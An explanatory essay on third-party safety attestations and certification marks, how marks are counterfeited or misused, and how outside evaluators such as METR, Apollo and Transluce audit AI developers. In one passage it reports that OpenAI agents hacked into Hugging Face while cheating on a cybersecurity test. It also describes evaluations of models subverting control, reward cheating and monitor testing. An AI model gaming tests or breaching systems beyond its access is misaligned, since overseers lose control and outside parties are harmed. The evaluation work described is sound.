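# Third-Party Safety Attestations for AI Developers and the Misuse of Certification Marks

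## What a safety attestation is and how a certification mark carries it

A third-party safety attestation is an outside body's signed statement that a named product, process or organisation met stated safety criteria at a stated time or over a stated period. A certification mark is a logo or phrase that its owner licenses to other firms to show that their goods, services or organisation met the owner's standard. The mark exists because most people who depend on an attestation will never read it. For example, someone buying a heater sees a small symbol on the back but not the test file, which stays with the laboratory.

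Such statements are routine for electrical goods, food suppliers and company accounts, but still new for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, financial statements or food supply chains. Customers, insurers, investors and governments have reason to want a developer's safety claims checked, but much of the relevant detail is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. Older industries have long dealt with the same problem, and the paper borrows much of its design from them.

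### The parties behind one mark

Suppose an employer in the United States buys a power strip for an office. The manufacturer, which is the certified firm, sends samples and documents to the certifier, a private laboratory that tests the design against a published safety standard and decides whether it passes. If it does, the laboratory authorises the manufacturer to put the laboratory's registered mark on the product. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, requires this kind of approval for many types of electrical equipment used at work, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the arrangement.

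The scheme owner writes the rules of certification and usually owns the mark. For the UL mark, common on American appliances, the scheme owner and the certifier are the same organisation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, allows for this and for schemes owned by a trade association or a government authority. The technical test standards often come from another body, such as the American National Standards Institute.

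An auditor gathers and judges the evidence. For the power strip, some of that work happens after certification, when field engineers visit the factory, normally unannounced (UL Solutions, 2023). They check whether the strip coming off the line matches the one the laboratory evaluated, including the markings on its components (UL Solutions, *Follow-Up Services*).

Certifiers also need to be checked, which is called accreditation. In the American workplace scheme, the regulator, OSHA, does this itself. It reviews a laboratory's application, generally inspects the laboratory on site, publishes a preliminary finding for 30 days of comment, and then audits the laboratory regularly. The laboratory must apply for renewal every five years and must be completely independent of the manufacturers and users of what it certifies. Recognition covers only named test standards and named sites, so a genuine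 mark from a recognised laboratory can still fail to meet OSHA's requirements if a site outside that recognition issued the certificate. In many other fields, national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Above them is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which since January 2026 has combined the work of two earlier bodies, the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation.

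The employer is the relying party because it acts on the mark without seeing the evidence. So does the government inspector who checks the strip in the office for the mark. The regulator has authority over employers but not manufacturers, so nobody orders the manufacturer to get certified. The manufacturer pays for certification because its customers need certified equipment.

The manufacturer attaches the mark, and IAEI Magazine's *UL Question Corner*, a column for electrical inspectors, describes the mark on a finished unit as the manufacturer's own attestation that the unit met UL's requirements when it was made. A buyer therefore relies on both the laboratory, which vouches for the design and the samples it examined, and the manufacturer, which vouches that the unit sold matches them. The factory visits are a check on the manufacturer's claim.

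### Declarations, tests, certificates and audit reports

Many official-looking symbols involve no outside body. According to OSHA, the CE mark on goods sold in the European Union indicates that the manufacturer has declared that the product meets EU requirements, which may or may not include product safety. ISO/IEC reserve the word "declaration" for this kind of statement by a firm about itself. If a firm pays a consultant and controls the consultant's work, the result still counts as the firm's own. An AI developer's published safety report on its own model is therefore a declaration, and so is one that a contractor drafts under the developer's direction. A third party must be independent of the provider of whatever is being assessed and have no interest in it as a user.

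A test determines one or more characteristics by a set procedure, for example how hot a cable runs under a given load. A laboratory's test report can contain excellent measurements without being an attestation. For an attestation, someone must still review the results, decide whether they fulfil the requirement and, if they do, issue a statement saying so. When an independent body issues the statement, it is a certification.

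Buyers easily confuse two kinds of certificate. The power strip has a product certificate. A food manufacturer may instead hold a management-system certificate to ISO 22000, which means that an assessor found procedures in place for identifying hazards, controlling them and recalling bad batches. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* says that such a certificate does not certify the food itself, guarantee that the company will never have to recall products, or mean that the certifier has verified full compliance with the law. ISO publishes the standard but does not certify anyone. Separate certification bodies do the assessing, so the letters "ISO" on a banner don't show who assessed the factory.

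An auditor's report, by contrast, is a text of several pages, addressed to named readers, that gives a conclusion at a stated level of confidence. Outside financial accounts, the general international standard is ISAE 3000, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly than the certification world does. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, usually the company, measures the subject, and the auditor concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the subject. For AI, checking a developer's reported test results would be an attestation engagement, and running new tests on the model would be a direct engagement.

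An auditor's confirmation that a company's report is accurate does not necessarily mean that the company's safeguards are adequate. A company that truthfully reports weak safeguards can receive a clean conclusion unless the criteria also set a minimum standard for the safeguards.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Audits vary in depth, and the standards require auditors to disclose how far they went. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who gives reasonable assurance has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. An auditor who gives limited assurance does less work and accepts a higher risk. The conclusion is then worded negatively, stating whether the auditor, given the procedures performed, has come across anything that suggests a material misstatement. The work must still be enough to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is clearly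 more than inconsequential.

IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), a set of model texts from staff of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, shows how this reads in practice. The limited-assurance version concludes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company's report is unfairly presented. It also states that this gives substantially lower assurance than a reasonable-assurance engagement. These texts follow a newer standard, ISSA 5000, which IAASB (2025) says will replace ISAE 3000 for sustainability reports when it takes effect in December 2026. ISAE 3000, which is more general, still applies to subjects without a standard of their own.

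"Limited" and "reasonable" assurance describe how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, favorable or not. Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to AI developers by proposing four AI Assurance Levels. They note that an auditor could in principle find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so "high assurance" does not mean "very safe."

### What an attestation must fix

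The IAASB's model report is also a good example of a complete attestation. Its object is the sustainability report of a fictional ABC Company, on specified pages of the annual report. The criteria are a published set of disclosure standards, and the period is one financial year. The assessor is an independent firm that names the ethics code it follows, and the evidence comes from procedures under a named standard. The report also states its limits: the auditor gives no assurance on the rest of the annual report, and most of the previous year's figures had never undergone assurance.

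The statement loses its meaning if any of the five is missing. Without a fixed object, readers can mistake a finding about one product for a finding about the whole range. Without criteria, they can take "safe" to mean whatever they hope it means. If they do not know what evidence the assessor saw, they cannot tell a month of testing from an afternoon of interviews. They also need to know who the assessor was, because independence and competence are qualities of particular people and firms.

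An attestation applies as of a particular date, which readers easily forget. According to the IAEI Magazine column, the UL mark covers a product as it was when it was manufactured. If an electrician later modifies a certified switchboard, the mark stays on the cabinet, but only a new field evaluation can establish whether the switchboard still complies.

### Why buyers need a mark

A mark shows that some attestation exists but leaves out nearly all of this detail, including the date, the scope and usually the criteria. Buyers accept the loss because without the mark they would know even less. In the legal study *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)*, Fromer (2017) notes that buyers often cannot observe the certified characteristic at all, for instance when it concerns a firm's production methods or a part hidden inside the product. Buyers cannot tell from the outside that a power strip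 has thin wiring, for example, until it overheats.

When buyers cannot judge quality, careful sellers are at a disadvantage because they pay for safety while careless competitors make the same claims for less. Economists call this problem adverse selection. Brundage and colleagues expect it in AI too, where responsible developers pay for precautions that customers cannot verify. A certification mark helps if careless sellers find it harder to get than careful sellers do.

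American law tries to protect that quality of the mark. An ordinary trademark identifies the seller, and its owner may refuse to let anyone else use it. According to Justia's *Certification Marks Under the Law*, a certification mark is instead displayed by others, and its owner must set standards, apply them consistently, control the mark's use and not sell the certified goods. Fromer attributes the last rule to the fear that a certifier with its own products would refuse to certify qualified rivals.

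The law does much less to prevent buyers from misunderstanding what the mark means. Fromer's example is the Good Housekeeping seal, which shoppers may take as a sign of a generally good product when it indicates that the product performs as intended. Even an attentive buyer may never discover the mistake, because the certified quality is often one that the buyer cannot see. Buyers could easily make this kind of mistake when a word as broad as "safe" is applied to a company that makes many AI systems.

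### How much a mark should change a buyer's estimate

Probability theory gives a simple way to state what a mark is worth. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate on new evidence, reads:

P(safe | mark) = P(mark | safe) × P(safe) / P(mark)

The left side is the probability that a firm is safe given that it displays the mark, which is what a buyer wants to know. P(safe) is the share of all firms that are safe, P(mark | safe) is the share of safe firms that display the mark, and P(mark) is the share of all firms that display it.

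Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of firms are safe, that every firm applies, and that 95% of the safe firms and 20% of the unsafe ones pass and display the mark. Among 1,000 firms the result is:

| | Mark | No mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe firms | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Unsafe firms | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| All firms | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

P(mark) is 650 out of 1,000, or 0.65, so the formula gives 0.95 × 0.60 / 0.65, or about 0.88. A marked firm therefore has about an 88% chance of being safe, up from 60% before the buyer looked for the mark. An unmarked firm has only about a 9% chance. The mark is informative, but roughly one marked firm in eight is unsafe.

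The probability that a marked firm is safe depends mostly on how often unsafe firms pass. If certifiers cut that pass rate from 20% to 10%, the probability rises from 88% to about 93%. If they instead pass every safe firm, up from 95%, it stays at about 88%. If unsafe firms pass as often as safe ones, it is 60%, the same as without the mark, however strict the paperwork looks. The probability also depends on the share of applicants that are safe. With the original pass rates but only 20% of firms safe, it falls to about 54%.

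The crucial number is the pass rate among unsafe firms. It is close to what ISAE 3000 calls engagement risk, the risk of an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. Limited assurance openly accepts more of this risk. Buyers rarely know the pass rate, and to estimate it, someone would have to find out later which certified firms had been unsafe all along.

The figure also covers more than bad testing. An unsafe firm can end up with a mark because the assessor looked at the wrong thing, saw too little or judged leniently, because the firm changed after passing, or because it copied the logo. These failures arise at different points in a chain from the firm to the buyer: object, evidence, judgement, mark, continued validity, accountability. Someone chooses what to examine, an assessor collects evidence about it, and a certifier decides whether the evidence meets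 the criteria. The firm then displays the mark, and somebody has to keep checking that the finding still holds. Accountability concerns who answers for a mistake, which the certificate alone does little to settle. ISO/IEC state that the assurance an attestation conveys does not, of itself, amount to a contractual or other legal guarantee.

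## What third parties currently attest about AI developers

As of late November 2026, no recognised mark certifies that a frontier AI model (one of the most capable in existence) is safe. Outside bodies do issue many statements about the companies that build these models. Some are certificates or reports on a company's procedures and computer security, which a corporate customer may ask for before signing a contract. Others are research reports on how a particular model behaved, or on how well a developer argued that its risks were low.

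A certifier needs published criteria, and there are no agreed criteria for the safety of frontier models. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit should involve. California passed a law in 2026 on standards for the private bodies that would do such audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. However, rules about who may audit a developer do not specify how safe its models must be.

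### Certificates and reports about a company's controls

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international management-system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. To get a certificate, a company must adopt an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and check whether its procedures work. A commercial certification body then reads the documents and interviews staff. The certificate normally runs for three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

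The public usually sees only the certificate, with the company's name and a line or two on scope, and not the audit report. The certificate covers procedures, as the food manufacturer's ISO 22000 certificate does. An auditor may check that the company assessed a model's likely impact before release, but does not test whether the model would help someone build a weapon. The company also sets its own limits on acceptable risk, so a cautious developer and a reckless one could both hold the certificate if each follows its own process.

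A SOC 2 report covers a service company's controls over its systems and its customers' data. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, wrote the criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines the controls against them. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

These reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company described its controls fairly and designed them suitably as of one date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. Suppose a developer has a rule that engineers lose access to its model weights (the numbers a model learned in training, which a thief could copy) on the day they leave the company. For a Type 1 report, the accountant reads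 the rule and looks at the mechanism for closing accounts. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also checks when accounts actually closed for a sample of people who left during the period.

A Type 2 report is much better evidence, but only for the period and systems it covers. A developer could get a clean Type 2 report on its customer-facing service even if the examination excluded the research computers that hold its unreleased models. Customers typically receive the full report under confidentiality terms. They can't learn from even a perfect report whether the model deceives its users or assists attackers, because the accountant doesn't examine that.

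AIUC-1 certification depends more directly on how an AI product behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that arranges insurance against AI failures, launched the standard in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Assessors review the applicant's controls and test the agent, for instance by trying to make it leak data. A certificate lasts a year, and the assessors repeat the technical tests every quarter.

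In October 2026 the AICPA partnered with AIUC on a new assurance certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Business risk matters most to the firm that buys an agent and to its insurer. The agent is often a customer-service product built on another company's model, and its certificate provides little information about how that company trained the model or how well it guards the weights.

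The European Union's AI Act will require a CE mark on "high-risk" AI systems. This legal category includes systems that screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in machinery. For most stand-alone systems, the provider will check its own documentation and quality management against the Act, then declare that the system complies and apply the mark. An outside assessor, called a notified body, will be involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices, where other EU law already requires one.

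The first of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, the CE mark will apply to systems with a particular high-risk use. The general-purpose models behind ChatGPT and Claude fall under separate rules in the Act and will not get their own CE mark.

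### Evaluations of models and of developers' risk arguments

A few research organisations and government institutes produce most of the outside evidence about how frontier models behave. Their findings often appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Unless the evaluator also publishes its own report, readers have only the developer's account of the results.

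The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge useful for biological weapons, and try to get around the models' safeguards. In late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, the two published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Neither institute licenses models, so their tests appearing in a developer's system card does not mean the government approved the model.

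METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. It tests some models before release, and by June 2026 it had published such an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. More of its recent work examines what developers claim about their own models. Its *Featured Research* list includes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October 2025 and March and May 2026.

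In a review of this kind, the developer writes an argument that some risk is low, then METR reads it alongside non-public material and judges whether it holds. The May review concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had concluded in February that this risk was very low, but METR (2026) did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion.

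METR reviewed Anthropic's next report, from August, more favourably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader who knew only that METR had "reviewed" both reports would miss the criticism in each. The second review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered.

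METR has sometimes assessed more than one company or model at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR said that, except where noted, none of the companies had withheld further information important to the report's conclusions.

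An investigation at OpenAI that summer was shorter and more difficult. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that in July, agents inside OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

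METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research had the deepest access on record so far. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered the figure very uncertain and thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

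Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help others speed up too. The study also measures speed and sets no pass mark, so it could not serve as a safety certificate even if it were published in full.

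Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessment relied on public information and publicly accessible products. When developers granted more access, they usually did so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. The paper places the best current practice at the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, who have first-hand knowledge of these arrangements but whose organisations would also benefit from more demand for audits.

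Work published since then supports much of that account. METR has expanded its assessments beyond finished models to include developers' internal use of AI and their reasoning. But most are still one-time assessments of a single model, document or incident, and in every case the developer had to agree to give the evaluators access.

### The pledges of September 2026

Embedded evaluation is meant to overcome these limits. The evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems, instead of receiving a finished model shortly before release. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI and proposed using embedded evaluators to verify the slowdown.

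As Krywko reported, Amodei promised access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and a right to publish. Anthropic would be able to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

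Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, doubted that access to files would be enough. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents may make no more progress than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also objected to any right to redact. The contracts that followed differ widely on access and redaction.

### What Anthropic has contracted

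The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture already had a commercial partnership, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, as Tom's Guide notes. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended.

METR got much broader access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information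 or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic does not plan to give every evaluator these rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. It also plans an intermediate arrangement in which evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could challenge publicly. Talks with Hugging Face and several other organisations were still at an early stage in October.

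The METR contract comes close to what Amodei promised. Its main exclusion is the models' architecture, which may matter for some technical questions. But a team that can use the same systems as the company's own risk staff has a good chance of noticing something that nobody thought to show it.

### What OpenAI has contracted

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, the assessors may get saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as calling this "deep access".

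Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, has the most clearly defined questions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An assessor can confirm or reject claims like these, so the result could resemble a formal attestation more than an ordinary research paper does.

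Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

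METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, and it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR will choose its own priorities within that run and may sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

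Transluce, another nonprofit laboratory, will review the tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training to look for problems such as deception and manipulation. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot, which was due to begin in early December and last six weeks. Transluce's team can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined.

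The agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results on unreleased OpenAI models. The public report will cover released models, and the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Customers would therefore not learn of the most worrying result if it concerned an unreleased model.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. It will monitor training runs and help find faults, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may make the models safer, but it mainly informs OpenAI, so it gives outsiders little to rely on.

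The main dispute is whether all this meets Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also linked the programme to its commitments under the voluntary White House accord on AI, but Mowshowitz points out that it did not mention Altman's promise.

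On the published terms, OpenAI has not yet given employee-like access. The best evidence comes from Transluce, which signed one of the contracts and writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones is also a critic, but its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The arrangements are still a large improvement on the six days investigators got after the Hugging Face attack. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

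### The inventory in late 2026

The table lists the main statements and contracts. The embedded evaluations are recent or have not started, so their publication terms describe only what the parties have agreed to. The first full reports will show how heavily the companies redact.

| Statement or contract | Object | Assessor | Access | Period | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's procedures for managing AI | Certification body | Documents and interviews | Three years, with annual checks | Certificate; audit report stays private |
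| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of security and data controls | Accounting firm | Internal documents and systems | One date | Report for customers, usually confidential |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and working of the same controls | Accounting firm | Also records of the controls in use | Usually 3 to 12 months | Report for customers, usually confidential |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and the controls around it | Independent auditor | Controls and technical tests | One year, with quarterly tests | Certificate |
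| CE mark under the AI Act | A system with a high-risk use | Usually the provider itself | Provider's own records | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Mark and declaration |
| AISI and CAISI tests | A model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Government institutes | Agreed with the developer | Before release | System card, sometimes a separate report |
| METR reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | The developer's argument that a risk is low | METR | Non-public material | One risk report at a time | Public review |
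| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Agents used inside four companies | METR | Agreed with each company | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Public report |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Six METR staff | Close to that of internal risk teams | From October 2026 | No veto; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | SecureBio | Narrow | One review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
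| Accenture at Anthropic | Model behaviour and adversarial tests | Faculty | More limited than METR's | Early stage | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Signs that models subvert control | Six Apollo staff | Selected models, records and staff | Four months | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | METR | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run | Public reporting planned |
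| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Staff whom OpenAI approves | A handful of models and selected tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Released models only; full version to a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Goodfire | Internal models and systems | Continuing collaboration | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

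## How certification marks are misused and how misuse is policed

Most buyers see only a certifier's logo, and some companies exploit this. They copy a logo they never earned, keep one after the certificate has lapsed, or use a certificate for one factory to suggest that the whole business is certified. Others design a seal that looks like an outside body's. A company can also break no rule but carry a mark that the certifier granted without checking much. Regulators, lawyers and researchers have recorded examples of all five in older industries, though some of the records are much better than others.

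### Counterfeit marks and what they cost honest firms

A counterfeit mark appears on goods that the certifier never approved. Weller's *Counterfeit Certification Marks* describes iPhone and iPad power adapters that carried a fake UL mark. Their label also read "Designed by Abble in California", a misspelling that showed they were counterfeit. Weller also describes a lawsuit the American Petroleum Institute brought against Tailor Made Oil for falsely claiming a licence to use the institute's engine-oil marks, which the two sides settled. A Missouri company pleaded guilty to importing thousands of lamps from China with counterfeit safety labels.

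Most fakes are harder to spot than the adapters, and according to Weller, the goods are usually substandard and sometimes dangerous. Certifiers have formed an international network, coordinated by INTERPOL, to pursue counterfeiters through criminal cases as well as civil lawsuits.

Counterfeiting also harms people who never buy a fake. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, 570 safe firms and 80 unsafe ones displayed the mark, which gave a marked firm about an 88% chance of being safe. Suppose that a quarter of the 320 unsafe firms that failed the test, or 80 firms, display the mark anyway. The calculation becomes:

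P(safe | mark) = 570 / (570 + 80 + 80) = 570 / 730 ≈ 0.78

The certifier's tests are as good as before, but more than one marked firm in five is now unsafe, up from one in eight. Seeing the mark used to raise a buyer's confidence in a firm's safety by 28 percentage points, from 60% to 88%, but now raises it by only 18.

The 570 honest holders lose as well. If a buyer would pay up to $100 for a product from a safe firm and nothing for one from an unsafe firm, that buyer would pay up to about $88 for a marked product before the copying and only about $78 afterwards. Each honest firm loses roughly $10 a sale even though it paid for the tests and passed them. Some may decide that certification is no longer worth the fee, and each one that drops out lowers the share of safe firms among those still showing the mark.

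If all 320 failed firms copied the mark, every unsafe firm would display it, but only 95% of safe firms would. A marked firm would then have only a 59% chance of being safe, slightly less than a firm picked at random would have. The same arithmetic applies when unsafe firms display expired marks or marks from a careless certifier.

### Marks that outlast the checks behind them

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a California non-profit that awarded privacy seals to websites. Its published rules required every member to be recertified each year, so that TRUSTe could catch changes such as new uses of personal data or a new owner. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices deceptive business practices, alleged in its complaint against the company, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, that TRUSTe had not conducted the annual review in more than 1,000 instances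 between 2006 and January 2013.

In a settlement the FTC announced in November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status and which companies took part in its programmes. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March.

PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), a reprint of a newspaper report, includes TRUSTe's defence that the missed reviews made up less than 10% of those scheduled and concerned clients with multi-year contracts. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, said that 90% of those clients had signed two-year contracts and so got a review every other year. Even on this account, a visitor who relied on the promise of annual reviews could have seen a seal based on a review almost two years old.

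TRUSTe itself had let the reviews lapse, so the websites in this case were not hiding an expired certificate. According to the complaint, some clients' privacy policies also still called TRUSTe an independent non-profit in 2013, although it had become a for-profit company in July 2008. TRUSTe had written that description for them, and it kept recertifying clients that used it.

### Scope inflation

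Scope inflation means presenting a certificate for one site, product or system as if it covered more. In Bob the QE's *CB Registration Marks*, an online discussion among quality managers, an auditor recalls a large manufacturer printing certification logos on literature that also listed its service centres, which the certificate did not cover. The auditor recorded this as a breach and blames such mistakes on overenthusiastic marketing staff. Nobody can check the story, which names no company, but it shows how easily the mistake happens.

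A better documented case involves Webhancer, which made software that tracked people's web browsing. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) lists Webhancer among TRUSTe's certified members and notes that observers had sometimes seen its software install itself without the user's consent. TRUSTe (2006) confirmed the certification but said that software raised issues beyond its requirements for websites. It said Webhancer would have to submit the software to a separate programme that TRUSTe was about to launch.

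A visitor who saw a privacy seal on Webhancer's site would reasonably assume that someone had examined its tracking software, even if Webhancer never advertised the software as certified. Neither Edelman nor TRUSTe claims that it did.

### Self-awarded seals

Some sellers certify their own products instead of going to an outside body. Dorsey & Whitney's *FTC Seal of Disapproval for “Selfie” Certification Marks* covers three FTC cases. In one, two brothers who owned a trampoline company promoted their products with the logo of "Trampoline Safety of America" and praise from the "Bureau of Trampoline Review", both of which were fronts for the brothers. In another, the paint maker Benjamin Moore put its own "Green Promise" mark on its paints. In the third, Moonlight Slumber sold baby mattresses under a "Green Safety" shield of its own design.

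The brothers who sold trampolines invented an organisation, while Benjamin Moore and Moonlight Slumber merely failed to make clear that the seals were their own. The FTC objected in all three cases because buyers would expect an independent judgement. A seller may give itself an award if it clearly tells buyers that it has done so.

### Marks granted without real checks: the Energy Star test

The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy run Energy Star, an American label for energy-efficient products. In 2009 and 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how hard it was to cheat the scheme. Its investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that all four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download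 the product labels before the programme had approved any of their products.

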